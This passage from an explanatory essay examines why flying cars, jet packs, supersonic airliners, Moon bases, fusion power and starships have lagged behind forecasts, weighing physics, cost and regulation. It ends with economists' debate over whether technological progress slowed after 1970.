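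Dubai certified its first purpose-built air taxi terminal, beside the international airport, in July 2026, and a second at Dubai Marina in November. But service cannot begin until Joby's aircraft and operations have the remaining approvals (Browning, 2026, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*). The city had aimed to start service by the end of 2026. It now plans to start with two aircraft in the first half of 2027 (Christou, 2026, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*).

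The Chinese carmaker XPeng has revived the flying car as two vehicles. Its "Land Aircraft Carrier" is a six-wheeled van that carries a two-seat electric aircraft, so no single vehicle has to both drive and fly. XPeng reports more than 7,000 orders, expects to charge no more than two million yuan and plans deliveries from mid-2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏“陆地航母”订单破7000台 计划2027年年中量产交付，售价或不超过200万元* (2026). The aircraft still needs certification, and owners will need a pilot's qualification to fly it.

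### Noise, landing sites and failure in the air

Helicopters have offered flights between city rooftops and airports since the mid-twentieth century. New York Airways flew passengers from the roof of the Pan Am building in Manhattan until May 1977, when the landing gear of a parked helicopter collapsed while its rotor was turning. The blades killed four people on the roof and a piece of one killed a pedestrian on the street below, and the rooftop service never reopened.

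Even a vehicle that works perfectly is hard to land in a street. The one-tonne vehicle in the earlier example would blow air downwards at about 40 metres a second, faster than the minimum wind speed of a hurricane, so it would need a clear pad, with people and loose objects kept well away. The air-taxi terminal at Dubai's airport covers about 3,100 square metres and has two pads. It could handle 170,000 passengers a year, fewer than one for every 500 who use the airport.

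Noise has become less of an obstacle. Rotor noise rises steeply with the speed of the blade tips, so several slow propellers can be much quieter than one fast rotor. In tests with NASA, Joby's aircraft produced about 45 decibels on the ground when it flew 500 metres overhead, less than a normal conversation. But take-offs and landings are louder, and at full capacity the Dubai terminal would have more than a hundred of them a day, assuming four passengers a flight.

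A private pilot's licence in the United States requires at least 40 hours of flying, and most students take longer. Pilots also have to judge the weather, which causes some of the worst accidents. Automation could remove the need for most of this training, as EHang intends, but the manufacturer has to prove that the software can handle whatever a pilot would.

When a car's engine fails, the driver can usually roll to the side of the road. An aeroplane can glide, and the air rushing up through a helicopter's rotor can keep it turning long enough for a controlled landing. An aircraft held up by small fixed propellers can do neither, so it needs spare rotors. The EH216-S has 16 rotors and can keep flying after some fail, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). Spare rotors do not help if a software fault or an empty battery stops them all at once.

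### Did regulation and lawsuits stop private flight?

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that the technology was ready decades ago and that regulation and lawsuits stopped it. American factories built 17,811 private and business planes in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. Over those years, US courts increasingly held manufacturers liable for accidents, sometimes in planes that were decades old. Insurance costs rose sharply, and in 1986 Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft. Certification was so expensive that manufacturers kept selling old designs instead of improving them. Hall thinks that without these burdens, growing sales would have paid for better and cheaper machines, as they did with cars. He also links the decline to a wider slowdown, which he blames on flat energy use.

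Prices support part of Hall's argument. After inflation, a new Cessna 172, a four-seater that has changed little since the 1950s, costs roughly three times as much as it did in the late 1970s. An accident involving a piloted aircraft of another type also delayed EHang's pilotless aircraft in 2026, which further supports Hall.

High fuel prices and interest rates around 1980 also contributed to the collapse, as did a large stock of used aircraft that lasted for decades. Production recovered only partly after Congress limited lawsuits in 1994, barring most claims against manufacturers over light aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, but in 2007, the best year of the recovery, US factories built about 3,300 aircraft, less than a fifth of the 1978 total. Private flying was already a minority activity before the lawsuits. In 1978, American factories built about 500 cars for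 every aircraft. Countries with courts less generous to plaintiffs did not develop mass private flight either.

Safety is a bigger problem for Hall's argument. American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At that rate, if Americans covered their yearly road mileage in light aircraft at 130 miles an hour, they would have around 250,000 fatal accidents a year. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year. Better aircraft and automatic controls might have reduced the accident rate, but nobody has shown that they could have cut it by a factor of ten or more with ordinary commuters flying.

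The United States also regulates one category of aircraft very lightly. Since 1982, anyone there has been able to fly a single-seat "ultralight" without a licence, and the FAA does not have to certify its design. The Helix, an electric ultralight that takes off vertically, went on sale in 2024 at $190,000, with a range of about 32 kilometres. Few commuters would want one anywhere at that price and range. Hall's supporters can reply that the rules limit an ultralight's weight and keep it away from towns, where it would be most useful.

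Regulation and lawsuits probably shrank an already small industry, but the hardest problem has been making flying cars safe enough for ordinary people at a price they could afford. Electric motors and automatic flight have made this easier, though the batteries that power the motors have shortened the cars' range.

### Jet packs

Wendell Moore, an engineer at Bell Aerosystems in New York State, built the Rocket Belt with money from the US Army. On 20 April 1961 Harold Graham flew it 34 metres in 13 seconds. A silver catalyst broke down concentrated hydrogen peroxide into hot steam and oxygen, which rushed out of two nozzles. The fuel lasted 21 seconds, so the pilot wore a timer that warned him when to land.

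A rocket has to carry everything it throws downwards. With an exhaust speed of about 1,250 metres a second, the Rocket Belt used roughly a kilogram of peroxide every second. A larger tank would not have helped much, because the extra fuel also has to be lifted. According to the rocket equation, hovering for one minute takes fuel equal to 60 per cent of the combined mass of the pilot and empty pack, and hovering for ten minutes takes fuel equal to 110 times that combined mass.

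A jet engine avoids this limit by taking in air, which provides the oxygen and most of the mass that the engine pushes down. Bell flew a jet-powered version in 1969. Modern packs burn about three kilograms of fuel a minute in several small turbines developed for model aircraft and drones.

| Model | First flown | Source of lift | Typical or claimed flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Rocket Belt | 1961 | Hydrogen peroxide rocket | 21 seconds |
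| Bell Jet Belt | 1969 | One jet engine | About 5 minutes |
| Martin Jetpack | 2008 | Petrol engine and two fans | About 30 minutes |
| JetPack Aviation JB series | 2015 | Two to six jet engines | About 10 minutes |
| Gravity Industries jet suit | 2017 | Five or six jet engines | About 5 minutes |

The Martin Jetpack flew longest because its fans moved more air, as expected from the hover formula. But it was too big and heavy to wear, and the pilot stood in a frame that rested on the ground. The company closed in 2019 without putting it into regular production.

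A jet pack pilot also has little protection if an engine fails. Someone who falls from ten metres hits the ground at 50 kilometres an hour, and a parachute needs more height to open. Pilots therefore practise over water, close to the ground or on a safety line. The jet suit costs over $400,000, and its exhaust is loud and hot. Rescuers in northern England tested it in 2020 and reached a mock casualty on a hillside in 90 seconds, compared with an estimated 25 minutes on foot. Britain's Royal Marines have tried it for boarding ships. These uses are plausible, but they don't create a mass market.

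The main limit on jet packs has been flight time. Jet engines increased it from seconds to minutes, but it has barely improved since Bell's 1969 version. Lifting a person with an outlet small enough to wear takes a great deal of power, and a person can carry only so much fuel. Batteries would shorten flights further because they hold far less usable energy per kilogram than fuel.

### Supersonic airliners

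An aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than that, the waves pile up into a cone-shaped shock wave behind it. People on the ground hear a sonic boom when the cone passes over them, so the boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, flew at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2) and spread its boom over a strip roughly 80 kilometres wide. The pressure rose by only about a thousandth of an atmosphere, but so suddenly that it could rattle windows and startle people indoors.

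In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing about eight sonic booms a day. By the end, 27 per cent of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over US land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, traces the ban to opinion surveys like this one.

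The same shock waves carry away energy that the aircraft's engines have to replace. At cruising speed Concorde's drag was about a seventh of its weight, while a Boeing 747's was about a seventeenth. Concorde also needed a narrow body, which left room for only 100 seats. On an Atlantic crossing it burned about 0.8 tonnes of fuel per seat, four or five times as much as a 747.

Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde, several times the original estimate. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, three months before the US ban took effect. Other airlines followed, and only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft. They flew 14 of the 20 that were built. British Airways made an operating profit for much of the time it flew Concorde, because the two governments had paid for its development and enough passengers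 accepted very high fares. Services ended in 2003, after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000 and demand fell.

Robert Heinlein forecast airliners that would charge a cent a mile, or about eight cents after adjusting for inflation to Concorde's last years. Concorde was faster than the airliners he forecast, but a return ticket between New York and London in those years cost about $12,000, or $1.70 a mile.

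The United States has begun to relax its legal restriction on supersonic flight. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise limit. The FAA proposed its rule at the end of June 2026, and the administration wants the new limit by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). The limit would apply to the noise that reaches the ground, whatever the aircraft's speed.

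One way to meet such a limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air where airliners cruise and about 340 near the ground. Below roughly Mach 1.15, an aircraft at cruising height is slower than sound at ground level, so its shock wave bends upwards before it reaches anyone. The Colorado company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this effect with its small XB-1 aircraft in January 2025. At Mach 1.15, a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States would take about 3.3 hours instead of 4.4.

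NASA is trying a different solution with the X-59, whose long, thin nose keeps the shock waves from merging. The aim is a soft thump instead of a boom (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). NASA plans to fly the plane over American towns and ask residents what they hear.

Boom's planned airliner, the Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over the sea, but the company has not flown one yet. It is supposed to fly between New York and London in three hours and 40 minutes, according to *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026). Concorde usually took about three and a half hours. Boom expects lighter materials and newer engines to bring fares down to those of business class.

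The ban on supersonic flight over land mattered less than the cost of fuel per seat. Airlines were always free to fly faster than sound over the oceans, yet nobody built another supersonic airliner after Concorde. Lifting the ban would open more routes and spread the development costs over more aircraft, but it would not reduce drag, so the Overture will still need enough passengers willing to pay for the extra fuel.

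## What has held back Moon bases, fusion power and starships?

Moon bases, fusion power stations and slower-than-light starships also break no physical law. But a Moon base or a power station is useless until most of it works, and a starship would need more energy than any country produces in a year. Governments have paid for most of the work so far, so progress has depended on political support as well as engineering.

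### The price of leaving the Earth

To reach low Earth orbit, a rocket needs a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Engines that burn methane and oxygen average an exhaust speed of about 3.5 kilometres a second during the climb. By the rocket equation, the starting mass is e to the power 9.4/3.5, or nearly 15, times the final mass. Propellant therefore makes up 93 per cent of the rocket's mass at lift-off, which leaves 7 per cent for the tanks, engines and payload. Dropping empty stages on the way up allows a larger payload, but it is still usually less than 5 per cent of the lift-off mass.

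Going from Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes about 6 kilometres a second more, partly because the Moon has no air to slow a ship down, so its engines must do the braking. In a vacuum, the exhaust from the same engines reaches 3.7 kilometres a second, so each tonne landed requires about five tonnes in Earth orbit. Multiplying this ratio by the one for reaching orbit gives about 74 tonnes on the launch pad for each tonne on the Moon, if the rocket drops no stages.

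Launch prices have fallen a long way, though not steadily.

| Rocket | Cost per kilogram to orbit | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V, 1967 to 1973 | About $12,000 in today's money | Building and launching one more rocket |
| Space Shuttle, 1981 to 2011 | About $55,000 | The whole programme's cost, spread over its flights |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | About $3,200 | List price with a full load |
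| Falcon 9, shared flight, 2026 | $7,000 | Price for a small satellite |
| Starship | No published price | Forecasts of $200 or less |

Brown (2026) warns in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that the figures for the Shuttle, Falcon and Starship measure different things. The Falcon prices come from Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), which also reports that a place on a shared flight cost only $5,000 a kilogram in 2019.

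Launch costs have fallen by 96 per cent since 1960, according to research that Choi (2026) describes in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*. Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026) reports that the price per kilogram fell by 21.2 per cent each time the total cargo ever launched doubled. At that rate, another tenfold fall would take almost ten more doublings, or about 800 times as much cargo as all rockets have carried so far. A faster fall would need an advance such as a fully reusable rocket that can fly again within days.

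Launch is also only part of the cost. Each kilogram landed on the Moon requires putting five kilograms into orbit, which costs about $16,000 at Falcon 9's list price. The American company Astrobotic has advertised delivery to the lunar surface at $1.2 million a kilogram, and most of the difference pays for the lander.

### From Apollo to Artemis

NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, and the Apollo programme took more than half of that. NASA now receives about a third of one per cent. These shares exaggerate the cut because the federal budget has grown so much, but after inflation NASA's 1966 budget was still about two and a half times today's. In 1969 a group of presidential advisers proposed a lunar base and a Mars landing in the 1980s. President Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle. The RAND panel that forecast a Moon base by 1984 had expected the space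 programme to keep to its timetable.

In April 2026 the crew of Artemis II flew around the Moon without landing, the first people to travel there since 1972. NASA plans to practise docking with one or two lunar landers in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027, and to land a crew near the lunar south pole in 2028. As of late October, the docking test had no firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA will not choose between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers until tests make the choice obvious (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, which has reached orbit but has not yet been shown to do more (Mogg, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Needs To Be Fully Operational By 2028*). Both landers would probably have to refuel in orbit, which no spacecraft has done on that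 scale.

Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan* describes an 11-year, $30 billion programme that would lead to a permanent outpost by 2036. The plan includes 79 launches, 73 landers, four habitat modules and a 20-kilowatt nuclear reactor. Apollo cost roughly $300 billion in today's money, so NASA hopes to build a base for about a tenth of what it spent on six short visits. It is relying on cheaper rockets and on private companies that pay part of the development costs.

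The early signs are mixed. NASA expected up to four robotic landers to leave for the Moon in 2026, but none had launched by late October (Foust 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). Companies had flown four landers for NASA in earlier years, and only one fully succeeded. China postponed a robotic mission to the lunar south pole hours before its planned launch. The Artemis crewed landing has already slipped from 2024 to 2028.

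Political support for a Moon base may be harder to secure than hardware. The Space Review's *The Moonbase moment* notes that NASA's 2027 budget request had no separate funding line for the base, and that the agency had said little about how many people would live there or what they would do. A White House official gave "because we can" as the first reason for building it. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, has said that very little of the past year's progress would have happened without competition from China. Apollo also depended on a race, and its funding fell before the United States had won.

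### Health in low gravity

More money would buy launches, landers, spare parts and time to test them. It would also pay for covering habitats with a few metres of lunar soil, which would block most radiation. Dust is a harder engineering problem because lunar grains are sharp, electrically charged and get into bearings and space suits, but engineers can study it with machines before anyone moves in.

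Nobody knows whether people can stay healthy for years in low gravity. In weightlessness, astronauts who don't exercise enough lose about 1 to 1.5 per cent of the bone mineral in their hips each month. Frank Rubio once spent 371 days in orbit, but nobody has spent much more than three days in the Moon's gravity, which is a sixth of the Earth's. People have experienced Martian gravity, 38 per cent of the Earth's, only for seconds at a time in aircraft. Japanese researchers kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the International Space Station. The animals' muscles did not shrink, but the type of muscle fibre changed as it does in weightlessness.

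A permanent town would also need children, and there is no evidence on human pregnancy or growth in low gravity. If the Moon's gravity, a sixth of Earth's, proved too weak, settlers could live in rotating habitats, at a much higher cost. More money would speed up the research, but following children to adulthood would still take years.

### The space elevator

A space elevator would carry vehicles to orbit without rockets. The vehicles would use electric power to climb a cable running from the equator to a counterweight beyond geostationary orbit, which is 35,800 kilometres up. A satellite in that orbit circles once a day and so stays above the same point on Earth. Arthur C. Clarke made the idea famous in his 1979 novel *The Fountains of Paradise*.

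The cable has to support its own weight, so it must be thickest at geostationary height, where the tension is greatest, and taper towards the ground. The ratio of the two cross-sections is

e^(48.4 million × ρ/σ)

where ρ is the material's density in kilograms per cubic metre and σ is its strength in pascals. The number 48.4 million is the energy, in joules, needed to lift one kilogram from the ground to geostationary height, allowing for the Earth's rotation. For the strongest steel wire the ratio is about 10⁵⁵. For the best commercial carbon fibre it is about 240,000, without any margin of safety. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, would bring it below three, but laboratories have made bundles of that strength only a few centimetres long.

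In a talk that Wright reported, Charles Adler said cost is why no space elevator has been built. But nobody can yet make the cable, which makes the cost hard to estimate and the material the more immediate obstacle.

### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a neutron. It releases 17.6 million electronvolts, about four million times as much as burning one carbon atom. Both nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, which would cool at once if it touched a wall.

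The fuel must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to replace what escapes. The physicist John Lawson worked out this balance in 1955. The helium nuclei heat the plasma at a rate proportional to n² times the reaction rate, where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre. The plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to nT/τ, where T is the temperature and τ is the confinement time, the stored heat divided by the rate at which it leaks out. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, the reaction rate grows roughly as T², so the plasma can keep itself hot if

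n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

with T in thousands of electronvolts (one thousand electronvolts is 11.6 million degrees) and τ in seconds. Physicists call the left-hand side the triple product.

Tokamaks and laser machines take opposite approaches to this target. A tokamak holds a plasma about 250,000 times thinner than air in a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. At 170 million degrees, that plasma must keep its heat for about two seconds. A laser machine crushes a fuel pellet that flies apart in about a ten-billionth of a second, so the fuel must be some 20 billion times as dense as the plasma in a tokamak.

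Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, track experiments by triple product and scientific energy gain. Scientific energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy sent into the reaction chamber, including any the fuel doesn't absorb. The best triple product in tokamaks rose more than ten thousandfold between the late 1960s and the 1990s. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.67.

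### From ZETA to ignition

An early announcement of controlled fusion turned out to be a mistake. In January 1958, physicists at Harwell in England reported that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine filled with deuterium, had reached about five million degrees and was emitting neutrons. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas, and British newspapers promised limitless power from seawater. By May, further measurements had shown that the neutrons came out with more energy in one direction than in the other. Instabilities in the plasma had been accelerating a few nuclei into the rest, so the neutrons could not be used to measure the temperature of the gas as a whole. Heating the gas further would not have made this process a source of power.

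Ten years later, Soviet physicists reported a temperature of about ten million degrees in a tokamak. This time British physicists took a laser to Moscow, measured the plasma independently and confirmed the result.

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California carried out the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than went into its target. Lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that held a pellet smaller than a peppercorn, and the pellet released 3.15 megajoules. In April 2025, another shot released 8.6 megajoules, 4.1 times the 2.08 megajoules that the lasers delivered.

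These figures leave out the electricity that powers the lasers, which is about 300 megajoules per shot. Even the 2025 shot returned less than 3 per cent of that energy. The 8.6 megajoules equal 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, enough to make roughly one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A one-gigawatt power station would need about 290 such shots every second, along with far more efficient lasers and very cheap targets. The facility fires its lasers about once a day on average, and its main purpose is research on nuclear weapons.

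### ITER and the private companies

ITER, a tokamak that 35 countries are building in southern France, is supposed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the whole site may draw a further 300 megawatts of electricity. ITER will have no generators, but if it did, they would turn its 500 megawatts of heat into only about 200 megawatts of electricity.

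In late November 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into place. The news agency Xinhua reports that the last two should follow by mid-2027, after which workers will weld the ring together. First operation was originally planned for 2018, then for 2025. The current plan is to run fusion experiments with deuterium alone in 2035 and full-power experiments with tritium later.

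Private companies hope to overtake ITER with smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts is building SPARC, a tokamak designed for a gain above one, and plans to switch it on in 2027. SPARC's magnets use superconducting ceramics that physicists discovered in 1986, so engineers planning reactors in the 1970s had no such magnets. Its magnetic field is more than twice as strong as ITER's. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field, so SPARC could produce almost 30 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER.

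Other companies have further to go. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced that its plasma had passed 12 million degrees (MindLounge, 2026, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*). At that temperature, deuterium and tritium react about 40,000 times more slowly than at 170 million degrees. Fuse, a Californian company, reported in August the highest neutron yield of any fusion company, 1.27 trillion in a single shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot would have released less than four joules, enough to lift an apple about four metres. Also in August, Pacific Fusion began building its research campus in New Mexico, according to the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026).

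A fusion reactor with a high gain would still need a supply of tritium and durable walls. A one-gigawatt power station would consume about 140 kilograms of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is around 25 to 30 kilograms, most of it from Canadian fission reactors. The station would therefore have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons from the fusion reaction hit it. No reactor has bred tritium at that scale. The same neutrons would weaken the steel of the chamber, and engineers have no neutron source intense enough to test full-size parts.

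### Too little money or too hard a problem?

Supporters of fusion often blame its delay on low government funding, and their best evidence is an American plan from 1976. In it, the Energy Research and Development Administration estimated when a demonstration power station could open at five levels of funding. The estimate was 1990 with the largest useful budget, 2005 with a moderate one, and never with the lowest. In 1980 Congress passed a law aiming for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it never provided the money. From the 1980s, US spending stayed below even the lowest level in the plan. In 1986 the government closed a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore, California, as soon as it was finished, without running any experiments on it.

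The 1976 plan's dates depended on physics that nobody yet understood. Around 1980, physicists found that the harder they heated a tokamak's plasma, the faster it lost its heat. German researchers found a partial solution by accident in 1982, when a strongly heated plasma suddenly calmed down and held its heat about twice as well. ITER's design relies on this effect. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that a Swiss team has only now found a reliable way to predict how much heating triggers it.

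Well-funded projects also missed their targets. The main American tokamak of the 1980s was supposed to produce as much power as it took in, but it reached only about 27% of that. Computer models for the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility predicted ignition by 2012, but it didn't happen until 2022. ITER's delays came partly from faulty components and from dividing the manufacturing among its members, so more money would have helped only in part.

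Underfunding probably delayed fusion by a decade or two, especially after 1985, when physicists knew what the next machine should look like but had to wait for governments to pay for it. But full funding would almost certainly not have produced a power station by 1990, because the required magnets, computer models and knowledge of turbulence did not yet exist. Demand was also weak. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and a fusion station that opened today would have to compete with cheap solar power and gas.

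### Starships below light speed

A 1,000-tonne ship, about two and a half times the mass of the International Space Station, has about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at a tenth of light speed. The world uses that much energy in about nine months. The figure assumes a perfect engine and leaves out the energy needed to stop.

No amount of chemical fuel could get a starship to a tenth of the speed of light. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, the rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass with nearly 2,900 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has only about 80 digits. A fusion engine with an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres a second would need a ratio of only 20, or 400 if the ship also had to brake.

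Laser light could push the ship instead, so that it carried no fuel. But accelerating 1,000 tonnes at a hundredth of a g would take about 15 trillion watts of reflected light for almost ten years, which is three quarters of the power the world now uses. Millis concludes that technology based on known physics, however refined, cannot take people to another habitable world within a lifetime. He reaches this conclusion because of the mass and power required, although no physical law forbids the trip.

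Project Orion, which ran in the United States from 1958 to 1965, would have driven a spacecraft by exploding nuclear bombs behind it. A thick steel plate on shock absorbers would have caught the blast. In 1959 the team used ordinary explosives to fly a one-metre model some tens of metres high. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space made a real flight illegal, and NASA and the Air Force had no mission that needed it. Freeman Dyson, who had worked on the project, published a design for an interstellar version in 1968. It would have used 300,000 hydrogen bombs, one every three seconds for ten days, to reach about 3 per cent of light speed.

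Between 1973 and 1978, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, an uncrewed probe that would fly past Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away, after a journey of about 50 years. It would have weighed 54,000 tonnes at departure, nearly all of it fuel. Electron beams would have ignited 250 fusion pellets a second for almost four years. The fuel included about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that the designers proposed to extract it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

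In the same period, G. Harry Stine published a programme for star flight in huge ships where generations would live and die on the way. Centauri Dreams' *A Program for Star Flight* (2013) reviews Stine's eight reasons for going and finds profit the least convincing today. Forty years after Stine's article, spacecraft still left the Earth on chemical rockets, and nobody had a fusion engine.

Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner and Stephen Hawking announced in 2016 with a promised $100 million, aimed to reduce the energy needed by making the craft tiny. A 100-gigawatt laser array on the ground would push a sail and chip, together weighing a few grams, to a fifth of light speed within minutes. At that speed, a two-gram craft would have only about 3.7 × 10¹² joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a large power station produces in an hour. The sail would have to be almost perfectly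 reflective, because a sail four metres square that absorbed even one part in 100,000 of the light would take in about 45 times the heat of full sunlight in space. The craft could not slow down, and nobody has shown how a transmitter that small could send pictures home over four light-years. By 2025 the project was on hold, after spending about $4.5 million.

The table gives travel times to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, at each craft's top speed.

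| Craft | Top speed | Time to cover 4.24 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1, launched in 1977 | 17 kilometres a second | 75,000 years |
| Dyson's bomb-driven ship | 3.3% of light speed | 130 years |
| 1,000-tonne ship in the example | 10% | 42 years |
| Daedalus | 12% | 35 years |
| Starshot | 20% | 21 years |

Long journeys also give people a reason to wait. A ship that left today at 1 per cent of light speed would reach Proxima Centauri in 424 years. A ship ten times as fast, launched a century later, would arrive about 280 years before it.

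## Did technological progress slow down after about 1970?

Many of the disappointments began within a few years of each other. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, the United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, and American production of light aircraft collapsed after 1978. American productivity growth also slowed in the early 1970s. No single cause explains all the missing technologies, although the timing suggests one and writers have proposed several. Physical and economic limits on particular machines explain more of them than anything else.

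A general slowdown can explain only the absence of technologies that physics allows. Even with unlimited money, cheap energy and no regulators, a sealed box could not propel itself, and a message could not overtake light through ordinary space. Warp drives need undiscovered physics. More research might have shown sooner whether that physics exists, but it could not have made warp drives possible if it doesn't.

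### Productivity before and after 1970

Economists measure technological progress indirectly, through total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when people find better ways to use the same workers and machines. In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) reports that it grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 0.64 per cent a year, about a third of the earlier rate, from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the first rate would multiply the output from the same inputs by about 2.5, and the second by less than 1.4.

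The measure also reflects changes that have little to do with invention, such as workers moving from farms to factories. By Gordon's own estimate, growth was slow before 1920 too, so the fast growth between 1920 and 1970 may be the exception that needs explaining.

Some economists suspect that the slowdown is partly a measurement error. RAND points out that digital services and intangible assets make productivity hard to measure. A free map on a phone, for example, adds almost nothing to recorded output, however useful it is. Around 1999, the economist John Kay replied that statisticians have always missed improvements in quality, so this error can explain a slowdown only if it has grown much larger. Statisticians also undercounted the benefits of antibiotics and clean water, and nobody has shown that the uncounted benefits of free maps and search engines are greater.

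### Energy use per person

J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for the lack of flying cars, measures progress by energy. In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), he starts from the historian Henry Adams's estimate that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or grew about 7 per cent a year. Hall calls the longer trend the Henry Adams curve and attributes 3 per cent to population growth, 2 per cent to better efficiency, and 2 per cent to growth in the energy each person used.

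American energy use per person followed the 2 per cent trend fairly well until the 1970s. It then levelled off at around 10 kilowatts, equivalent to ten electric heaters running day and night. If it had kept growing at 2 per cent a year from 1975, it would now be about 27 kilowatts.

People want energy only for the light, warmth and movement it provides, though, and American output per person has more than doubled since 1973 with no rise in energy use per person. Hall answers that efficiency was also improving throughout the earlier period, so its gains should have come on top of growth in energy use instead of replacing it. He says a modern computer does 10,000 times the work of a 1970 machine on a couple of small batteries, but that this has done little for waitresses and truck drivers. The energy curve shows that something changed in the 1970s, but not whether the cause was regulation,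 two sudden rises in the price of oil, or people having as much heating and driving as they wanted.

### Research and its results

The third measurement concerns research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

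Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is steady growth of 35 per cent a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so each researcher's productivity had halved roughly every ten years. The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. It falls to 8 if each company's research is counted only in proportion to the share that its patents link to semiconductors, and rises to about 350 for Intel alone.

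For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in that fall, and the larger number of researchers accounts for the rest. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so it had already fallen about fivefold before the 1960s, while the economy was growing fast. Declining returns to research therefore cannot by themselves explain why growth slowed when it did.

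The result also depends on counting progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips have gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as many transistors as the first. Counted in transistors added, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much as in the early 1970s. An essay published by the OECD makes the same point about maize. American yields rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre each year from 1980 to 2008, but their percentage growth fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year. Percentages are the right choice for explaining incomes, which people expect to grow by percentages, but are less suitable for judging whether inventors have run out of ideas.

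Other economists have tried to count ideas directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American companies for 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, while the growth of companies, after allowing for their patents, had declined. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the work, companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

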